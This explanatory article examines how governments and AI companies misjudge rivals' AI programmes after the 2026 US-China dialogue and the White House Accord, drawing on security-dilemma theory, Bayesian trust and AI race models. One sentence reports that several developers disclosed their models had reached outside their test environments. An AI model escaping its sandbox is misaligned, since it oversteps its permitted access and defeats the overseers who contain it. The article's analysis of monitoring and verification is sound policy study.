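# Misperception of rivals' AI programmes after states or companies formally de-escalate

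## What misperception and de-escalation mean, and what has been agreed on AI

Misperception of a rival's AI programme is a government's or company's false belief about what a competitor can do with artificial intelligence or what it intends to do. Most of what researchers know about such errors comes from cases in which governments misjudged one another's bombers, missiles and laboratories, both before and after signing treaties about them. The problem became a practical one for AI in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the technology and six American companies signed a joint safety pledge. After signing an agreement, each party still has to use what it can see to work out what the other is building, and it can go wrong by suspecting a programme that does not exist or by missing one that does.

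Formal de-escalation is a public agreement or declared commitment by rivals to limit, slow or manage their competition. Examples include a treaty that caps the number of missiles, a hotline that sets no limits on weapons, and a company's public promise of pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Unannounced restraint is not formal de-escalation. Two states can sign an agreement and remain in a rivalry, a lasting relationship in which they treat each other as competitors and threats.

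### Errors about capability and errors about intention

A misperception is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions. Uncertainty alone is not misperception, so an analyst who gives even odds that a rival has a secret training project has not yet made a mistake. An analyst can also reason well from misleading evidence and still form a misperception. Intentions are harder to judge than capabilities because no instrument measures them, and a leader's intentions can change the week after a foreign intelligence service has judged them correctly.

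The table sorts the errors by their subject and their direction. The examples are invented.

| | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A government concludes that a rival's new data centre is training a model stronger than any of its own. The centre is running a shopping app. | A company judges a competitor by its released products and puts it a year behind. The competitor has a much better model in-house. |
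| **Hostile intention** | A government takes a rival's slow reply to an incident warning for concealment. The rival's officials are still finding out what happened. | A company believes a competitor's promise to hold back a dangerous model. The competitor plans to release it as soon as that pays. |

An observer can judge a rival's capabilities correctly and still misread its intentions. This combination matters most in the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. A spiral results if each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds in kind. Spirals are especially unfortunate for security seekers, actors that want safety and would keep an agreement if they expected the other side to keep it. A security seeker can try to prove that it is one by sending a costly signal, an act that a hostile actor would find too expensive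 or risky to imitate.

Once rivals have an agreement, they also have to judge whether the other side is keeping it. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence of this. It can fail through a false alarm, which is wrongly concluding that a rival is violating the agreement, or through a missed violation, which is wrongly concluding that a rival is complying. These two failures do not correspond exactly to the categories in the table. For example, overestimating a rival's models leads to a false alarm only if the agreement restricts models.

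### What an AI programme consists of, and what outsiders can see

An AI capability programme needs chips, data centres, training methods and staff to produce models. Few firms make the most advanced chips and governments license their export, so foreign officials can track a good part of what a rival buys, though much less of what it smuggles, makes at home or rents abroad. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and satellites can find them, but satellite images don't show what the computers are running. Staff publish papers and change jobs, which makes their numbers and interests partly public. Training methods are harder to observe because they can be stored in a few files and known to only a few people. One such method is distillation, which trains one AI model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The owner of the copied model may notice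 an unusual volume of queries without learning what the copier made from the answers.

Internal models, which a developer has built and may use but has not released, are the hardest to see. Outsiders cannot test them without the developer's permission, so they tend to estimate the capability gap (how far one side's AI models trail another's, usually in months) from released models. If one side holds back more than the other, the estimate is off by the difference. AI also has poor distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden or military use of a technology from a permitted or civilian one, because the same chips can train a customer-service assistant or a tool for breaking into networks.

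A remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, shows how quickly an observer can move from the visible parts of a rival's AI programme to inferences about the hidden ones. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. He added that China was trying to build its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind". American officials can count orders for a licensed chip, but "many years" is an inference about Chinese factories, which they cannot count in the same way. Few orders could mean that China is falling behind or that it needs foreign chips less. Chinese organisations also rent computing power in overseas data centres, on which the Commerce Department had tightened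 its rules four days earlier. That capacity would not appear in a count of chips shipped to China.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The AI agreements of 2026 cover talks, warnings and internal checks. They amount to partial de-escalation, because none limits how capable AI systems may be, how many chips they may use or how fast they may improve. Without such limits, a government that overestimates its rival's models cannot accuse the rival of breaking a cap. The mistake can only affect the government's own plans, leading it to buy more chips or train faster, and there is no inspector or joint commission to correct it.

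After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington of 23–25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House's fact sheet agrees in substance, but it calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. In older usage it meant a machine that far surpasses human beings, but the dialogue is not confined to such machines. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, yet the English report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses "artificial intelligence".

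The dialogue obliges the parties only to meet and exchange views. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel, or what notice each side would give. This matters for misperception because, if Washington hears nothing through the channel, it cannot tell whether nothing has happened in China or Chinese officials thought an event too small to report. Beijing is in the same position. As of mid-November, the channel was not yet operational and communication was largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, separate from the AI channel, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree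 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks' purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This could reduce errors about capability a little, since each government would learn what its rival can measure, though not the scores. Bessent has also named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as subjects for later rounds, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The two governments have a common interest in warning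 each other about these dangers, and neither subject requires them to reveal how strong their best models are.

The only round of the AI dialogue on public record took place within a negotiation about tariffs, so whether the dialogue has held a full session depends partly on what counts as one. China's Commerce Ministry said that a "first dialogue" on AI took place during the September trade talks, before the leaders met (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, added that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it and that the two sides set the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. A search in early December found no report of that round, so it is unclear whether the two sides met on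 the day, met quietly or postponed.

Between the two rounds, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an oral understanding about the military use of AI. The main public source is Bessent, who described it in two ways on television the next day. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would permit an AI system to choose and strike a single target without a person's approval, so long as a person had ordered the operation.

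VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but that sentence does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. Even with an agreed definition of enough human participation, an outside observer would have great trouble checking it, because a strike chosen by a machine can look identical to one approved by an officer. Without a common text, either government could in good faith accuse the other of a breach based on its own reading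 of the understanding.

Everything else remains open to competition, and both governments have said so openly. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with the contest for AI supremacy, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, besides the new chip rules, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that the State Department said at its launch in December 2025 was not aimed at isolating any one country. VOA reported that China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the chip rules. None of these measures breaks the September agreement, which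 does not cover supply chains or exports, but Beijing has to judge Washington's intentions partly from them.

### What AI companies have agreed

The companies' agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories accept four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable at any given time. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too. Fourth, an independent committee of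 the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the faults. The wording about break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their own models had reached outside their test environments.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that no court can enforce it. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but named no members and did not say how it would work.

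Unlike the US–China agreements, the Accord provides for checking. The auditor checks whether a company's safeguards operate as intended and reports to that company's own board. None of the four layers includes a step where a competitor sees the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed common auditor and no single testing method. A clean report on one company may therefore not mean the same as a clean report on another. Each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A signatory that wants to know whether a rival is cutting corners has to rely on the regular meetings on standards and best practices, and on whatever the rival chooses to publish.

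Each company still decides its own speed, scale and use of internal models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some major companies have not signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, and all six signatory companies are American.

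On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for some of the promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the controls on its models by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Competitors will be able to learn fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor's findings will be much harder to learn.

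## Theory: why suspicion can outlast an agreement

Two governments that both want peace can still fear each other, because neither can see what the other intends and a wrong guess could be ruinous. A signed agreement adds one piece of evidence to what each side already believes, but a hostile government might have signed it too, and even a sincere one may have a different leader in a few years. Some theorists attribute lasting suspicion to errors of judgement, while others show that people who reason well would stay suspicious on the same evidence.

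### The security dilemma

John Herz, a German-American political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that groups with no authority above them fear attack and gather power for protection, which frightens the others into gathering more, even if none of them wants conquest. A year later, Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, added a psychological explanation. A government knows that it means no harm but tends to forget that its neighbour cannot know this. When the neighbour arms, the government therefore sees malice where there may be only fear.

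Jervis (1976) argues in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* that states create a spiral of insecurity when they assume the worst of one another, and that their leaders make it worse by forming rigid images of their own intentions and their rival's. But a spiral can start without any mistake. Van Evera notes in *Three Types of Spirals* that a state may take protective steps knowing that they threaten others. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, likewise treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral, since states that want only security can still have good reason to compete.

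In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain the choice facing such states. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit. For states, catching the stag means disarming together, and the worst outcome is to disarm alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player would most like to cheat a partner who cooperates, and in a single round cheating is the better choice whatever the partner does. A security seeker has the preferences of a stag hunter and a hostile actor has those of a player in the prisoner's dilemma, but a frightened security seeker may act the same way as a hostile actor.

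Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, reckoned that Britain would gain if it alone built a railway, lose if Russia alone built one, and merely waste money if both did. He concluded that building was, on balance, to Britain's advantage. Jervis pointed out that the memo omits the possibility that neither side would build, which is the outcome an agreement would have aimed for.

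States have reasons for caution that the hunters lack. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, and new opportunities may tempt it later. Jervis wrote that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that a rival would stay peaceful, though it could give warning. How cautious a state needs to be also depends on how vulnerable it is. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, but a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on this question of vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe would be "all but certain". People who believe that the first country to build a much more powerful AI will dominate the rest are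 in the same position as those advocates, so an agreement on talks does little to calm them.

Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether military technology favours attack or defence, and on whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The table gives the four combinations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reasons to strike first. | The dilemma remains but is milder. A state can protect itself with fewer arms than its rival has, and can react slowly. |
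| **Observers can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression may pay. States can buy defensive weapons and watch for a rival that starts buying offensive ones. | The safest case. States can defend themselves without alarming anyone, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually has it. Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous case because its leaders thought attack had a big advantage. Jervis argued that they would have been in the safest case if they had understood their own technology. Germany could have made itself secure with strong defences, and nobody would have gained by mobilising first.

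Researchers disagree about whether AI would favour attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports warnings that it could, for instance by helping to design new biological weapons or to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The paper also reports doubts about whether even a very advanced AI could overcome countermeasures.

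Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are unusually optimistic about distinguishability. They use "superintelligence" in its older sense, and argue that a project to build it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This might hold for a secret state laboratory, but it seems much less likely if superintelligence emerges from the companies and data centres that already serve ordinary customers. In that case AI falls in the top row of the table, where restraint is hard to demonstrate.

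### Habits of judgement

The security dilemma would exist even if leaders reasoned perfectly, which they do not. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) described habits that bias their judgements in predictable directions, and Jervis expanded on this work in his 1976 book. Three of these habits are relevant to what happens after an agreement.

People fit new evidence to the beliefs they already hold. Someone who sees a rival as hostile will interpret ambiguous facts, and even contradictory ones, to fit that view. They can explain a signed agreement as propaganda, a slow reply as concealment and a quick one as rehearsed. None of these readings is absurd on its own, but the bias is evident when nothing the rival could do would count in its favour.

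People also see a rival as more unified and calculating than it is. They mistake another government's accidents and internal quarrels for parts of a plan, and they tend to exaggerate their own place in that plan. This mistake is particularly easy to make with AI because private companies do most of the work. If a Chinese company releases a strong model in the week of a diplomatic meeting, an American official may interpret the release as a message from Beijing, when the company may simply have finished the model then.

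A third habit is to assume that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis's example is Secretary of State Dean Acheson's exchange with Senator Tom Connally at a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any country which felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. A rival that knows an alliance is defensive can object only out of bad intentions, but one that doesn't know this may object out of fear. Washington runs the same risk with its chip rules and the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative. American officials who think these measures are obviously defensive will wrongly take Chinese protests as proof of bad intentions.

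People who know about the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake and see an aggressor as merely insecure. Jervis thought British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances because they had concluded that needless hostility helped to cause the First World War. Hostile images can also soften. By the mid-1970s, 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. These habits therefore slow the correction of an error but do not prevent it.

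### Trust as a calculation

Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, asked how far suspicion would last without any of these habits. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which amounts to the probability that the other side is a security seeker. A state revises this probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The size of the revision depends on how much more likely a security seeker is than a hostile actor to do what the state has observed.

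Suppose a government gives its rival a 0.4 chance of being a security seeker, and the rival then signs an agreement. A security seeker would sign with probability 0.9 and a hostile actor with probability 0.6, since signing costs little and might lull the other side. The new level of trust is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5

The signature has improved matters only a little, because most hostile actors would have signed as well. Now suppose the rival also admits inspectors. Among those that have signed, security seekers do this with probability 0.7 and hostile actors with probability 0.1, since inspectors would probably find what a hostile actor wants to hide. Trust becomes

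(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

Admitting inspectors is a costly signal here even before they file a report, though monitoring errors would complicate how those reports are interpreted. If the rival refuses inspectors, trust falls to 0.25, which is lower than before it signed anything. Three in ten security seekers would refuse and be wrongly distrusted. The proportion could be higher in AI, where inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn where a data centre is vulnerable. If only three in ten security seekers would admit inspectors, admission raises trust to 0.75 but refusal lowers it only to about 0.44, so an observer should read much less into a refusal.

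An official's initial belief strongly affects how far the evidence moves them. One who initially puts the chance that the rival is a security seeker at 0.05 reaches only 0.36 after both the signature and the inspectors. That official and a colleague who began at 0.4 could still disagree widely after seeing the same events, without either reasoning badly. Persistent suspicion therefore does not prove that someone has the habits Jervis described.

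How much trust a security seeker needs before holding back depends on the stakes. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10 points, competing while the rival holds back at 7, competition by both at 4, and holding back alone at 0. If it expects a security-seeking rival to hold back and a hostile one to compete, it should hold back when its trust exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The signature alone does not raise trust that far, but the inspectors do. If holding back alone is worth −10 points instead, the government needs trust of 0.82, which the inspectors still provide. At −20 it needs 0.89 and should go on competing, even though it is 87.5 percent confident of the rival's good intentions. An agreement that reduces the damage from being cheated can therefore help as much as one that provides better evidence.

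The calculation also shows how two security seekers can get stuck. If each trusts the other at 0.4, both compete. A frightened security seeker and a hostile actor would both compete, so seeing the other do so should not change either side's trust. But a government that thinks its own good intentions are obvious will not consider that its rival may be acting out of fear. It will treat the rival's behaviour as proof of hostility, and its trust will fall further.

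Kydd's solution is to signal with a concession large enough that a hostile actor would lose more by making it than it could gain from deception, yet small enough that a security seeker would risk it before knowing whether the other side will respond. Experiments can test whether real people become more trusting when they receive such signals. In AI, a concession of this kind is hard to find. Attending a dialogue is too small a concession, since a hostile government would attend as well. Handing over the design of a leading model would be a large enough sacrifice to convince almost anyone, but few security seekers would dare to make it.

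### Can a rival ever know enough about intentions?

Some theorists doubt that signals can ever reliably show a rival's intentions. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), based his theory partly on the assumption that states can never be certain of one another's intentions. He argued that great powers seek as much power as they can get because a mistake could be fatal and no higher authority will rescue them. Sebastian Rosato, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), examined a rival's form of government, declarations, arms policy and past conduct as evidence of its intentions, and argued that a state with hostile plans could usually produce the same evidence as a peaceful one. Future intentions are even harder to know, because they may not have formed yet.

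Kydd and Charles Glaser accept that states cannot be certain of a rival's intentions, but argue that they do not need to be, because they are choosing between risks that include a needless arms race. A country that arms to the limit because it cannot exclude hostility may frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous. Glaser's work also suggests that evidence of intentions is more informative in some conditions than in others. If observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence is easier than attack, a state that wants only security can buy only defensive weapons and lose almost nothing. An aggressor that did the same would be giving up its plans, so the choice is evidence of a state's intentions. Kydd's main historical example is the series of Soviet concessions under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, which he thinks an expansionist leader would not have made.

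Kydd and Glaser's general argument is stronger. Mearsheimer's premise that nobody can be certain does not lead to his conclusion that everyone should assume the worst, as the example with a threshold of 0.57 shows. But their argument is harder to apply to AI, because a security seeker's preparations are difficult to tell apart from an aggressor's, which leaves it few easy ways to prove its intentions. If leaders also believe that the loser of the race will be at the winner's mercy, their thresholds will be close to the near-certainty that Rosato says they cannot have.

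Rosato's point about the future also applies after a successful agreement. Suppose that, for the government that reached 0.875, there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a security-seeking rival turns hostile, because its leader changes or its current leader's intentions do. After one year without fresh evidence, trust falls to about 0.79, already below the threshold of 0.82 in the second example. After three years it is about 0.64. A signature or a single inspection becomes weaker evidence over time, so a rival that wants to be trusted has to keep producing new evidence.

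### Models of AI races

Kydd's model concerns beliefs about what a rival wants. Three models of AI races instead cover how much it helps rivals to know what the others can do. In each, the race itself is dangerous because a developer can go faster by neglecting safety, and an accident would hurt everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory by another team is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity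 of 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know no one's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for two teams in two examples.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
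| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it is probably behind. When everybody's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that sees a strong rival just behind it has to reduce its precautions to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The bottom row shows an exception to the pattern in the top row, in which full information can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and teams gain a lot by neglecting safety.

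The assumption that the team with the highest score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states compete, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65 percent chance when it is 6, and is almost certain to win when it is 50. At the upper extreme of decisiveness, the highest score always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

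More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by more. The main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is high, as in the earlier model, but safer when it is lower. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6. Openness shows some rivals that they are far apart, so they relax, and others that they are close, so they hurry. When decisiveness is low enough, luck matters so much that hurrying is no longer worth the danger, and the calming effect dominates.

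The effect of transparency in an AI agreement therefore depends on what it reveals. Showing two governments that their models are level could make both less careful, unless the agreement also restrains how they respond. Showing one of them that it had imagined a rival's lead could have the opposite effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, when a belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead helped to drive a rapid build-up. Neither model contains misperception in the strict sense, because players who lack information still know the correct odds and are not given false estimates. The finding that ignorance can be safe applies to players who know they are ignorant. A confident but false belief that the rival is just behind could be as dangerous as a real close race.

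*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, examines when two states would choose to stop racing towards superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. The choice depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues did not allow. "Pause" is a slightly misleading word for an option closer to proceeding with maximum care, because one side still wins in the end if both pause.

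The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because each fears an accident more than defeat. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to, so the game is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

The formulas in the preprint's appendix give the boundaries. When the winner's advantage is at its maximum, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the preprint's scale) and the two states are exactly level, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in Trust, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both boundaries, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when it is 0.7 of the maximum.

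A change in the capability gap alone can change the outcome. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, two equally capable states are in Trust. If one leads by 0.2, enough for an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, the outcome becomes Subversion, in which the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard races. A government that wrongly believes it is that far behind would therefore race against a rival with which it could have kept an agreement, and better information about the gap would remove its reason to race. This is an inference from the formulas. In the model, both states know the gap, and Roussel and colleagues conjecture that adding uncertainty about it would make a pause easier to sustain, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

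Aditya Sinha, who works in public policy, applied the model to current events in a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that American companies pace their development while tighter controls on chips and distillation held China back. Sinha called this a plan for Subversion because it assumes that the laggard will keep racing. He added that in the model Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of an accident, and that cutting its supply of chips does not end it. The formulas support him, since widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the laggard slightly less willing to stop. The harm from a disaster at which it would pause rises from about 3.6 to 3.9. The controls would still help the leader, because the laggard's chance of overtaking a leader that pauses falls from about 38 to 18 percent.

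All these results depend on simplifications that matter for agreements. The states in the preprint choose only once, so neither can watch the other and respond. Roussel and colleagues chose its 15 percent risk figure in light of expert surveys, which vary widely. None of the three models includes inspectors. The most dependable result they share is that rivals take fewer risks when they care less about losing to each other. An agreement could make them care less without either side learning anything new about the other's AI models.

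### Ambiguity, speed and the fear of falling behind

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the main danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Their essays appeared in a collection by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

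Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they would do with it. She applies Jervis's argument that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Telling them apart is harder with AI than it was with missiles, because much of the progress is in code and private data centres. She concludes that faster development could be safer if it shortened the period before AGI. She also hopes that AGI would help governments predict how a rival will react to a move and so avoid blunders in a crisis.

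Kreps's argument assumes that progress is fairly visible, with governments able to observe such things as test results and the scale of training even if the designs stay secret. She admits that a state which opens up may lose out to one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. In the race models, clear information can make a race more reckless if it shows that the two sides are close, so ending ambiguity would not always bring calm.

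Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies in a hurry cut corners, and he points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also noted that outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Governments would also have less time. During the Cold War, the superpowers took years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first on incomplete evidence. Brundage proposes common safety standards with verification.

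Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of ambiguity. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Expectations have moved towards Brundage's forecast. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived. A shorter wait weakens the reason Kreps gave for hurrying. They still disagree about whether racers will let each other see enough, and Brundage has the stronger case there. The pressure that makes a company cut testing time also gives it reasons to hide its methods, so a faster race may well be more secretive.

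Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of AI progress matter more to stability than the actual rate. His main worry is preventive attack, in which a state uses force or sabotage to halt a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Leaders would have to believe both that falling behind would be intolerable and that attacking would leave them better off than waiting. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, and the means could range from missiles to untraceable hacking.

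The belief that sets off such an attack need not be true. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any country a reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power, because the defender can answer with decoys, hidden launchers and other countermeasures. If he is right, a country that loses the race will still be able to deter an invasion, but it could attack beforehand if its leaders believe it will not. Mueller compares such leaders with Japan's in 1941, who chose a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He does not think an attack is likely in all circumstances. Deterrence usually works between great powers, and China may be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the results.

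Reassurance is one of Mueller's remedies, but it can conflict with the others. Defending a data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, but leaving it exposed may reassure a rival by giving it a way to punish the state for misusing AGI. Sharing technology may calm a rival while making it more capable of attacking. Reputations also change slowly, because foreign observers can nearly always find some action that fits what they already suspected, so Mueller warns that restraint alone may not change their view much. He recommends talks between Washington and Beijing, and he advises whoever leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The American government would find that advice hard to follow even if it wanted to, because AI companies get more attention on the subject and can attract investment by promising more.

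## Theory: agreements that can only partly be checked

Verification produces false alarms and misses some violations, so rivals can come to suspect each other even when both are complying. Closer inspection would reduce these errors, but it would also reveal things that governments and companies have good reasons to hide even when they are complying.

### False alarms between honest parties

Suppose that 10 percent of the rivals who sign agreements cheat, and that each party checks the other once a year. The check catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 percent of compliers. Among 1,000 rivals it will produce 80 correct alarms about the 100 cheats and 90 false ones about the 900 compliers. The probability that an alarm means cheating is

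80 / (80 + 90) = 0.47

A government that treats every alarm as proof of cheating will be wrong more often than right, even though the check gives the correct result for 89 percent of rivals. The absence of an alarm is better evidence, because the check raises no alarm for 20 cheats and 810 compliers, so the probability that a rival in this group is cheating is 20/830, or 0.024.

False alarms also accumulate. A complier with a 10 percent chance of facing a false alarm each year has a 65 percent chance of facing at least one in ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If two compliers check each other, the chance that at least one of them faces a false alarm in that time rises to 88 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, so a mistake in one year does not make a mistake in the next more likely.

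As with trust, the conclusion depends on the starting estimate.

| Initial estimate that the rival cheats | After an alarm | After a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

The official in the bottom row still sees nearly a one-in-five chance of cheating after a year's check finds nothing. The official in the top row will dismiss an alarm as almost certainly false. One year's check will therefore not settle an argument between them.

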